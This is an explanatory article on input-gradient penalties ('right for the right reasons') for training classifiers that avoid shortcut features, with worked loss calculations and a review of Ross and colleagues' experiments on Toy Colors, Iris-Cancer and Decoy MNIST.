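# Training with input-gradient penalties to make models right for the right reasons

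## What does it mean for a model to be right for the wrong reasons?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Developers usually build one by collecting examples with known labels and adjusting the parameters (weights) of a model, often a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. They then test the model on a held-out set of examples not used in training. A model is right for the wrong reasons when it passes this test by using evidence that will no longer predict the label where people intend to use the model.

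Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They call it right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Accuracy is easy to measure, but agreement with expert knowledge is not, because nobody can simply read the rules off a neural network's weights. To discourage models from being right for the wrong reasons, they proposed having an annotator mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and penalizing the model during training for being sensitive to them.

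### Several rules for one training set

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. A standard fully connected network trained on these pictures learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

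The held-out pictures could not have exposed this. Developers usually make a held-out set by splitting one collection at random, so any coincidence in the training part is also present in the test part. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put the point in general terms. Training selects a predictor $f$ by approximately minimizing its expected loss on the training distribution $P$,

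$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. Many different predictors may reach nearly the same low value. A held-out set from $P$ tests them on the same distribution again, so it gives no ground for choosing between them, and the training procedure may return any of them. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified. They varied choices that leave held-out performance unchanged, such as the random seed, in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting models matched on held-out data and came apart on tests designed to probe particular behaviour.

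In practice, training often favors the unwanted rule. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects several explanations. The unwanted rule may be easier to learn, or the intended features may be noisier than the unwanted ones. Large networks can also memorize the few training examples on which the unwanted rule fails, and the training loss then no longer pushes them to learn a better rule.

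A *shortcut*, also called a "confounder" or "spurious feature", is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Location is the shortcut in the star and moon pictures. The same feature can be a shortcut for one use of a model and good evidence for another.

### Asthma and hospital tags

Ross and colleagues motivate their method with a pneumonia case from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who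 survived; 0.5 is chance.) A rule-based system in the same project learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

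Nobody observed the rule that asthma lowers risk inside the neural networks. The project's members inferred that the networks must have learned it because the rule-based system had. They knew several ways to repair this fault, but they set the networks aside because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had also learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but changing one weight corrected the error.

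Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with an additive model, whose terms a person can plot and inspect one by one. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also had the best AUC of the five methods they compared on the held-out patients, 0.857, so the usual check gave its top mark to a model with a dangerous rule in it. (Ross and colleagues describe the target as hospital readmission. That was the subject of the second case study in the 2015 paper; the pneumonia model predicted death.)

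Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the model is used for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurance but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer can take the care that asthmatics receive as given, but a doctor using the model would be deciding on that care.

D'Amour and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as an example of what they call a structural failure, which they distinguish from underspecification. The unwanted feature here carries information about the recorded outcome that the other features lack, so the model that scores best on the training distribution has to use it. When a problem is underspecified, a penalty only has to steer training towards one of several equally accurate models, but a penalty that fixes a structural failure will lower the held-out score. A developer who selects models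 by that score will then reject the repaired model.

Chest X-rays are the other standard example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital reached 0.861 on the combined test set. The trained network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, which suggests that a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

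A separate network trained to identify where an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

Zech and colleagues then tested this suspicion. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

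The shortcut extended well beyond the metal token that people often focus on when they retell this example. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have left the shortcut available in most of the image. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* similarly reports that COVID-19 models could still exploit differences between data sources after the images were cropped to the lungs. A method that asks people to mark irrelevant regions is much better suited to a coloured patch in a corner than to a trace spread over the whole image.

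### Measuring dependence on a shortcut

If developers know the shortcut and have recorded it for each test example, they can examine the cases where it misleads. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide examples into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A conventionally trained network was correct on 97.3% of test images on average and on 60.0% in the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Researchers still report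 average and worst-group accuracy together, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

Worst-group accuracy describes a whole test set. For a single prediction, we can directly measure the model's *reliance* on a feature, which is how much its output changes when we change or remove that feature. *Which Modality Decides* (2026) demonstrates this on a chest X-ray that carries an artificial token. Removing the token changes the model's prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", although nothing about the patient has changed.

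To measure how much a model relies on a region of an image, a tester must choose how to remove it. Painting the region grey, blurring it and filling it with plausible tissue may give different results, and every edit requires extra runs of the model. Many researchers therefore use an *attribution*, a score for each input feature that is meant to measure how much the feature mattered to a prediction. For images, people usually display the scores as a heat map, also called a saliency map.

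### What the input gradient measures

The attribution that Ross and colleagues chose is the *input gradient*. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$ be an input with $D$ features, such as pixel values, and let $f_k(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $k$. The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives

$$\nabla_x f_k(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_D}\right).$$

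Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value and the others stay put. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$f_k(x+\delta) \approx f_k(x) + \nabla_x f_k(x)\cdot\delta.$$

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses a linear function, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, as a simple example. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ everywhere, so the gradient completely describes this function, apart from any constant term.

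Because neural networks are not linear, the gradient at one point measures only how the output responds to small changes in a feature, not the effect of removing it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there as $x$ increases. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

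The same thing happens without a sharp corner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, where moving $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993, but the derivative at $x=1$ is only 0.034. This is usually called saturation: the feature has already had its effect, so changing it slightly makes little difference.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. They argue that the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary and is therefore the right quantity for controlling where the boundary runs. It also takes little enough computation to calculate for every example throughout training, and it does not require the developer to define removal.

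The annotator provides a *mask*, a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ is irrelevant to the label of example $n$ and $A_{nd} = 0$ if the model may use it. (Some later papers use the reverse convention.) Each example has its own mask, so an annotator can mark a token that moves from one corner to another. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, motivates this by comparing training to teaching: people who teach a task usually explain it, whereas a model in ordinary training receives only inputs and answers. The mask is a partial explanation, and the training loss uses it to shrink the input gradient wherever $A_{nd} = 1$.

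### Plausible and faithful explanations

An attribution can look right to a person without describing what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to humans, which researchers working with masks measure as agreement with the annotation. *Faithfulness*, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reaches its prediction.

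Their example of the difference is a classifier with a second component that writes a sentence to justify each decision. If the developers train this component on justifications written by people, it will produce sentences that people find sensible, but nothing guarantees that those sentences have any connection with how the classifier decided.

Heat maps are open to the same doubt. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes, since a map that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradient maps change a lot under this test, while maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, change little. This comparison is uncertain, because *Revisiting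 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task confounds the test and found tasks on which the two methods did equally well.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a method may be faithful enough for some models or inputs but not for others.

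Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. The explanations must still be faithful after training with the penalty, which is a stronger requirement than it may seem. An input gradient is at least computed from the classifier itself, unlike an explanation written separately. But once training has pushed the gradient to agree with an annotator's mask, the agreement is no longer independent evidence about what the classifier uses. As the saturated functions above show, a gradient can be close to zero even when the classifier relies on that input. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) still calls it an empirical question whether optimizing explanations changes a model's decision strategy in the intended way. Much of the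 research on explanation penalties since 2017 in effect tests whether explanations remain faithful under such training.

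## How does the input-gradient penalty work?

The input-gradient penalty is an extra term in the training loss. The term is large when a small change to a marked feature would change the model's output, so lowering the loss makes the model less sensitive to that feature. Researchers often call the method RRR, for "right for the right reasons", and some later papers call it Grad-Reg or R3.

### The three terms of the loss

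Suppose a training set has $N$ examples, $D$ features and $K$ classes. Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the model assigns to that class, and let $\theta$ be the model's weights. Ross and colleagues choose the weights that minimize

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log \hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}},$$

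where $A$ is the annotator's mask, with $A_{nd}=1$ for an irrelevant feature.

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. Since $y_{nk}$ is zero for every class except the correct one, each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its correct class. This contribution is 0 when the probability is 1, is 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

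The middle term contains the mask, $A_{nd}$. We compute $g_{nd}$ by adding up the log probabilities of all classes for example $n$ and differentiating the sum with respect to feature $d$. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ removes the derivatives for features that the annotator did not mark. Squaring the remaining derivatives makes positive and negative ones count equally. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of this term relative to the cross-entropy.

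An unannotated example has a row of zeros in $A$ and adds nothing to the middle term, so developers can annotate part of a dataset and still train on all of it. A mask of all zeros gives ordinary training, and a mask of all ones penalizes sensitivity to every feature.

The last term is weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting by keeping the weights small. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001. In a linear model the derivatives are the weights, so weight decay shrinks the derivatives too, but it does so for all features alike. In a deep network, small weights do not necessarily mean small derivatives.

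### A two-feature example

For example, a logistic regression model with two features computes a score $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and assigns class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a training example from class 1 has $x = (1,1)$, and the annotator has marked feature 2 as irrelevant.

A model with weights $(1,3)$ gives $z=4$, $p=0.982$ and a cross-entropy of 0.018. With cross-entropy alone, the model has almost nothing left to learn from this example, even though three quarters of the score $z$ comes from the marked feature.

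For the penalty we need the derivatives of the two log-probabilities with respect to $x_2$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_2} = (1-p)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial \log(1-p)}{\partial x_2} = -p\,w_2.$$

Their sum is $(1-2p)\,w_2$, which here is $-0.964 \times 3 = -2.89$. Its square, 8.4, is the penalty before we multiply by $\lambda_1$.

With weights $(4,0)$, the score is still 4, so the prediction and the cross-entropy are unchanged, but the penalty on feature 2 is zero. Weight decay alone would give a slightly lower loss to the model that uses the marked feature, because its squared weights add up to 10 rather than 16. Unless $\lambda_1$ is tiny, the input-gradient penalty outweighs this difference, and the model that ignores the marked feature has the lower total loss.

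Moving the weight to feature 1 does not raise the cross-entropy here because feature 1 can support the same prediction. If the marked feature carries information about the label that no other feature has, as asthma did in the pneumonia data, then reducing its weight raises the cross-entropy, and how far training reduces it depends on $\lambda_1$.

### Why the penalty uses log-probabilities

It might seem more natural to penalize the gradient of the probability itself. In the example that gradient is $p(1-p)\,w_2$, or 0.053, and its square is only 0.003. The factor $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as the model becomes confident, so the penalty nearly disappears on examples that the model already fits well. Doubling both weights makes this plain:

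| Weights | $p$ | Cross-entropy | Squared gradient of summed log-probabilities, feature 2 | Squared gradient of probability, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 8.4 | 0.003 |
| (2, 6) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 36 | 0.000004 |
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |

With weights $(2,6)$, the marked feature's weight doubles, but the probability version of the penalty falls by a factor of about 700, while the log-probability version rises fourfold. The two differ because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. Taking the logarithm divides each class's gradient by its probability, which offsets the gradient's shrinkage for the class with low predicted probability.

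Ross and colleagues give the more practical reason that penalizing log-probability gradients worked best in their experiments. In their plots for small networks with two-dimensional inputs, the probability gradients were sharpest near the decision boundary, whereas the log-probability gradients were more even within each region.

They also tried using only the log-probability of the predicted class. This performed about as well as the sum over classes but was slightly less stable, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the boundary. In the hand-worked example, this version would be weak because the gradient is $(1-p)\,w_2$, whose square is again 0.003. The two versions may have performed similarly in practice because the penalty has much of its effect early in training, before the model is confident.

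The sum has a weakness of its own. With two classes, the factor $(1-2p)$ is zero at $p=0.5$, so an example exactly on the decision boundary incurs no penalty however large $w_2$ is. This is awkward for a method whose stated purpose is to control the boundary. For $K$ classes, let $z_k$ be the score for class $k$ before the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. Then

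$$\nabla_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \hat y_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - K\hat y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k,$$

which is zero whenever the model gives every class the same probability. In practice the cross-entropy pushes examples away from such predictions, so few should stay there unless $\lambda_1$ is very large.

### Why it shrinks gradients, and only softly

An annotator who can mark irrelevant regions can usually mark relevant ones too, and a loss could reward large gradients in the relevant ones. Ross and colleagues decided against this because they had no way of knowing how large those gradients should be, whereas the obvious target for an irrelevant feature's gradient is zero. Even an important feature should often have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary.

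Ross and colleagues kept the marked features in the input because human annotations may be imprecise. Deleting them would be the simplest way to stop the model from using them, but if a mask drawn around a hospital tag also covered some lung tissue, that tissue would be deleted too. Under a soft penalty, the model can still use a marked feature if doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty.

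Giving each example its own mask also avoids assuming that a feature matters for every example or for none. In a nonlinear model, a feature may matter only in combination with others, which a single list of forbidden features could not capture.

Developers can also replace the squares in the penalty with absolute values. Ross discusses this version, which generally encourages many gradient entries to be exactly zero. It helped produce mortality models for sepsis patients that depended on few features at a time. On a set of small photographs, though, the gradients were not much sparser than with the squared version. Both experiments penalized all features, without an annotator's mask.

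### Training through a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for these steps by running the network forward to get an output, then working backward through the layers with the chain rule. If the backward pass continues past the first layer to the input, it yields the input gradient.

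The penalty is a function of the input gradient, so training on it requires computing how the input gradient changes when a weight changes. This is a mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to a feature and once with respect to a weight. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, had already trained networks with an input-gradient penalty. They wanted small changes in the input not to change the output, because they expected this to help the network generalize.

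Ross and colleagues added the mask and the aim of correcting an explanation. In his thesis, Ross shows that if the mask marks every feature and the penalty keeps only the log-probability of the correct class, the result is Drucker and Le Cun's 1992 penalty, except that they used a squared-error loss.

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the computation as ordinary backpropagation through a longer network. The forward and backward passes, joined end to end, form a network twice as deep whose output is the penalty. Each weight appears in both halves, so the penalty's derivative with respect to that weight has two parts, one from each half.

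Both parts are visible in the logistic example, where the penalty is $R = (1-2p)^2w_2^2$. Its derivative with respect to $w_2$ is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_2} = 2(1-2p)^2w_2 \;-\; 4(1-2p)\,p(1-p)\,x_2\,w_2^2 = 5.58 + 0.61$$

at weights $(1,3)$. The 5.58 is there because $w_2$ directly scales the gradient, and the 0.61 because $w_2$ also affects $p$. The weight $w_1$ affects the penalty only through $p$, so its derivative is 0.61.

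Gradient descent on the penalty therefore lowers both weights at first, even though nobody marked feature 1. The model can reduce the penalty by relying less on feature 2 or by becoming less certain. As $w_2$ shrinks, the penalty's gradient with respect to $w_1$ fades faster than its gradient with respect to $w_2$, because the gradient for $w_1$ depends on the square of $w_2$. Minimizing the cross-entropy can then raise $w_1$ again and restore the model's confidence.

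### Cost in time and memory

Most training time goes to each layer's linear operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. Etmann counts $2L-1$ of these operations in one training step for a network with $L$ layers and no gradient penalty, and $5L-2$ when the penalized gradient is not the gradient of the loss itself, as in RRR. For 50 layers, that is 248 operations instead of 99, about two and a half times as many.

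Measured times agree with this estimate. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalized the input gradient of a Swin Transformer, a large image classifier. A batch of images took 0.749 seconds in ordinary training and 1.848 seconds with the penalty. They used no masks, because they wanted to make the model resistant to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors), but multiplying the gradient by a mask would add very little time.

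Double backpropagation also uses more memory, because it differentiates through the backward pass and so must keep intermediate values, many of which software can discard after use in ordinary training. The software must also implement each operation's backward step with functions it can differentiate. *Chainer* (2019), a paper on the deep learning framework of the same name, warns that a naive implementation can create circular references between stored objects, which waste memory.

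*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) approximates the penalty with less computation by replacing the second derivative with a finite difference. The method finds the direction of the input gradient in one pass and then treats it as fixed. It moves the input a small distance $h$ in that direction and divides the change in the loss by $h$ to estimate the size of the gradient. This takes only two regular passes of backpropagation and was considerably more efficient on large networks. The same method should work with a mask if the input moves only along the marked features and the summed log-probabilities replace the loss.

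### Does the network have to be smooth?

In a ReLU network, the slope of each ReLU is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The penalty might therefore seem to provide no gradient for updating the weights.

Etmann explains that a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The slope in each region depends on the network's weights, so changing the weights changes the input gradient. The gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, which could make training on one example unstable, but training normally averages over a batch. Etmann fitted a tiny ReLU network to a sine curve and found that averaging over 256 points made the penalty almost smooth.

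On a much larger problem, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that averaging was not enough. They compared ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that uses ReLU, with versions that used the smooth functions GELU or SiLU instead. After training with the same gradient penalty, the ReLU network classified 16.9% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 60.3% for the GELU network. On adversarial images, their accuracy was 6.8% and 30.0%. When the researchers trained on adversarial examples instead of penalizing gradients, the two networks' accuracy on adversarial images differed by only about one percentage point, so the large gap came from combining ReLU with the gradient penalty.

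This does not rule out ReLU for RRR. Ross and colleagues used ReLU in all their 2017 experiments, in networks with two small hidden layers, and the penalty still changed what the models learned. The ImageNet experiment also penalized every pixel, strongly enough to make the model resist deliberate attacks, whereas an RRR mask usually covers a small part of the image. If RRR fails on a large ReLU network, though, developers can check whether ReLU is the cause. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found it extremely important to use an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and to start with a very low learning rate. Many newer models already use smooth activation functions. *DREG* (2026), which proposes a different derivative penalty, describes GELU, a smooth function, as the dominant choice in transformers.

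### Choosing the penalty weight

Developers usually choose a constant such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data. Because those data often contain the shortcut too, this can result in too weak a penalty.

Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the gradient term are roughly equal in size, which gave $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most of their experiments. When they varied $\lambda_1$, test accuracy was highest around the value that made the two terms similar in size at the start of training. Making $\lambda_1$ ten times larger or smaller than that changed accuracy little.

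A $\lambda_1$ of 1000 is less extreme than the worked example suggests, because an untrained network has small weights and uncertain predictions. If both weights in the example start at 0.1, then $p$ is 0.55, the cross-entropy is 0.60 and the squared gradient on feature 2 is about 0.0001, so the two terms are equal when $\lambda_1$ is about 6,000. At weights $(1,3)$, where the penalty was already more than 400 times the cross-entropy, they are equal when $\lambda_1$ is about 0.002. The value that balances the terms therefore depends heavily on when in training a developer compares them.

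The right value of $\lambda_1$ also depends on the units of the input. If a developer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, a one-unit change has 1/255 of the effect. For a model that makes the same predictions, every squared gradient is then about 65,000 times smaller, and $\lambda_1$ must be larger by the same factor to compensate. Marking more pixels adds terms to the sum, which calls for a smaller $\lambda_1$. A value copied from another project is therefore not a safe default.

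If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the cross-entropy has little influence on training and the model does no better than random guessing. The logistic example suggests one way this could happen, since predicting $p=0.5$ for every input brings the penalty to zero. Ross describes a different failure in a small two-dimensional problem with a penalty on all features, where an oversized penalty led the network to set its gradients to zero in certain places, usually near the edges of the training data.

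## What did the first experiments show?

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on three datasets, Toy Colors, Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST, which they built so that at least two rules would fit the training examples. Because they had planted the rules, they knew which features to mark as irrelevant. They used the same small network for all three datasets, with two fully connected hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The network has about 41,000 weights for Decoy MNIST, which has the largest inputs.

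### Toy Colors

The Toy Colors images are 5×5 pixels, and each pixel has one of four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels are all the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify every image correctly using only the corners or only the top row.

Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule whatever its random starting weights. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. As they increased $\lambda_1$ and the number of annotated examples, the largest gradient entries moved gradually from the corners to the top row, and over a wide range of settings the network was sensitive to both. Annotating about 5% of the examples was enough to switch the network fully to the top-row rule, and a change to the training batches made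 the share needed much smaller.

The network may rely on the corners because that rule has fewer patterns to learn. Four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. When Ross and colleagues penalized every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalizing the corners instead lowered accuracy until there were enough examples. A penalty that blocks an easy rule can therefore increase the amount of training data needed.

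The evidence for the switch is weaker than it looks, because Ross and colleagues observed it through the input gradient, which the penalty shrinks directly. Test accuracy can't show which rule the network followed, because both rules also hold in the test images. Testing the network on images with matching corners but a repeated colour in the top row would have shown this, but the paper reports no such test.

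### Iris-Cancer

To make Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues joined two well-known tables, one with four measurements of iris flowers and the other with 30 measurements of breast tumours. Each of the 100 rows describes one flower and one tumour. Tumours of one class are always paired with one iris species, and tumours of the other class with a second species, so the flower measurements are a shortcut for classifying the tumour.

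The unpenalized network had an average test accuracy of 92%. When Ross and colleagues removed the four flower measurements from the test data, accuracy fell to 81%. With about 33 test rows, one more mistake lowers accuracy by three percentage points, so they averaged over 350 random splits. After training with masks on the flower measurements, the network had almost exactly the same accuracy whether or not the test data included those measurements.

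This measures reliance directly, but it does not show that anyone needs the penalty for data like these. The flower measurements are in the same four columns of every row, so a developer who knew they were misleading could delete those columns instead.

The drop in accuracy to 81% showed that the flower features mattered, so Ross and colleagues could check whether explanations detected the shortcut. On Iris-Cancer, they compared input gradients with LIME, a popular method that alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Input gradients highlighted the flower features, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour table. Ross and colleagues allow that a table of continuous measurements may be an unusually bad case for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful pieces of the input.

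LIME is also much slower than input gradients. Explaining one Decoy MNIST image on a laptop took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with an input gradient. These are rough timings of unoptimized code, but at those speeds, explaining MNIST's 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and about three seconds with input gradients. A penalty that recomputes explanations throughout training is only practical at close to the speed of input gradients.

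### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a grey square, four pixels wide and four pixels high, to a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training set, the brightness of the square depends on the digit $y$:

$$\text{brightness} = 255 - 25y.$$

A zero gets a white square (255) and a nine gets a nearly black one (30). In the test set, the brightness is random, so the square no longer gives any information about the digit.

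On ordinary MNIST, the network classified 98% of training images and 96% of test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, its training accuracy rose to 99.6% and its test accuracy fell to 55%. In one test image, the network misread a seven as a three because of the square. Both LIME and input gradients highlighted the square in that image, so a person inspecting either explanation could have noticed the problem.

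Even 55% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the network had also learned something about the digits. Ross and colleagues suggest that the rule based on the square was not very simple to learn and that the digits were not very complex. The square could appear in any of four corners, and the network had to distinguish ten levels of brightness.

When Ross and colleagues masked the square in every training image, test accuracy matched the same network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST. The test images still contained squares of random brightness, which would still have caused mistakes if the network had relied on them much. In his thesis, Ross concludes from the tests on confounded data that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions". The accuracies on Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer support this, because neither result depends on interpreting the network's gradients.

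Decoy MNIST became a standard test for explanation penalties. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) still used it as one of two synthetic benchmarks for a new version of the penalty.

### Finding other rules without masks

All of these results depend on knowing what to mark. Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases where nobody knows the shortcut, which they call find-another-explanation. It uses the gradients of one model to make the masks for the next:

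1. Train a model with no masks.
2. Compute its input gradient for every training example, and mark the features with the largest entries.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the features with the largest gradients in the new model to the mask, and train again.
5. Stop when accuracy falls, or when the explanations stop changing.

The developer chooses a cutoff $c$ that determines which entries count as large. A feature is marked if its gradient is at least $c$ times the largest one, ignoring signs. With $c = 0.67$, the value that Ross and colleagues often used, gradients of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 would give marks on the first two features, because the threshold is 0.60. On their datasets this cutoff typically selected 2–5% of the gradient entries. If $M_c$ stands for this selection and $A_t$ is the mask used to train model $f_t$, the next mask is

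$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c[\nabla_x f_t].$$

The union means that a mark, once made, stays for all later models.

The result is a series of models that, ideally, are all accurate but use different evidence. A domain expert then chooses among them, and Ross and colleagues suggest looking first at examples on which the models disagree. The number of accurate models roughly indicates how much redundant evidence the dataset contains.

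On Toy Colors, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and did no better than guessing, as expected if only two rules work. But Ross and colleagues had raised $\lambda_1$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the third model, and they warn that its low accuracy may be misleading because such a large penalty could hide a third rule.

On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models had smaller gradients with respect to those measurements, lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. Choosing by training accuracy would therefore have favored the first model, despite its lower test accuracy.

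On Decoy MNIST, one round of masking was enough for models to recover the accuracy they reach on ordinary MNIST. In later rounds, the gradients also became easier to interpret. They often showed that brightening pixels along a digit's characteristic strokes would raise the predicted probability of that digit. The procedure became erratic when $\lambda_1$ was so high that the penalty exceeded the cross-entropy by a few orders of magnitude. By the last round, some models had started to use the grey squares again, possibly because the mask by then covered many digit pixels as well as the squares, so the penalty no longer favored the digits.

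Ross and colleagues also tried the procedure on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages, where the model had to distinguish messages in an atheism group from those in a Christianity group. The words with the largest gradients changed from round to round and mostly remained sensible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. They had not planted a shortcut in this dataset, so it is hard to judge whether any later model was better than the first.

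The procedure works best when the first model uses only one rule, as it did on Toy Colors. Ross's thesis describes a simple case where the procedure fails. Every example has two features, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature is enough to classify the examples, but an ordinary network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both gradients are then large, so the first mask covers both features and leaves none for a different model to use. The 2017 paper states that when the procedure stops, it has covered the space of possible models, but the thesis says only that it "may have".

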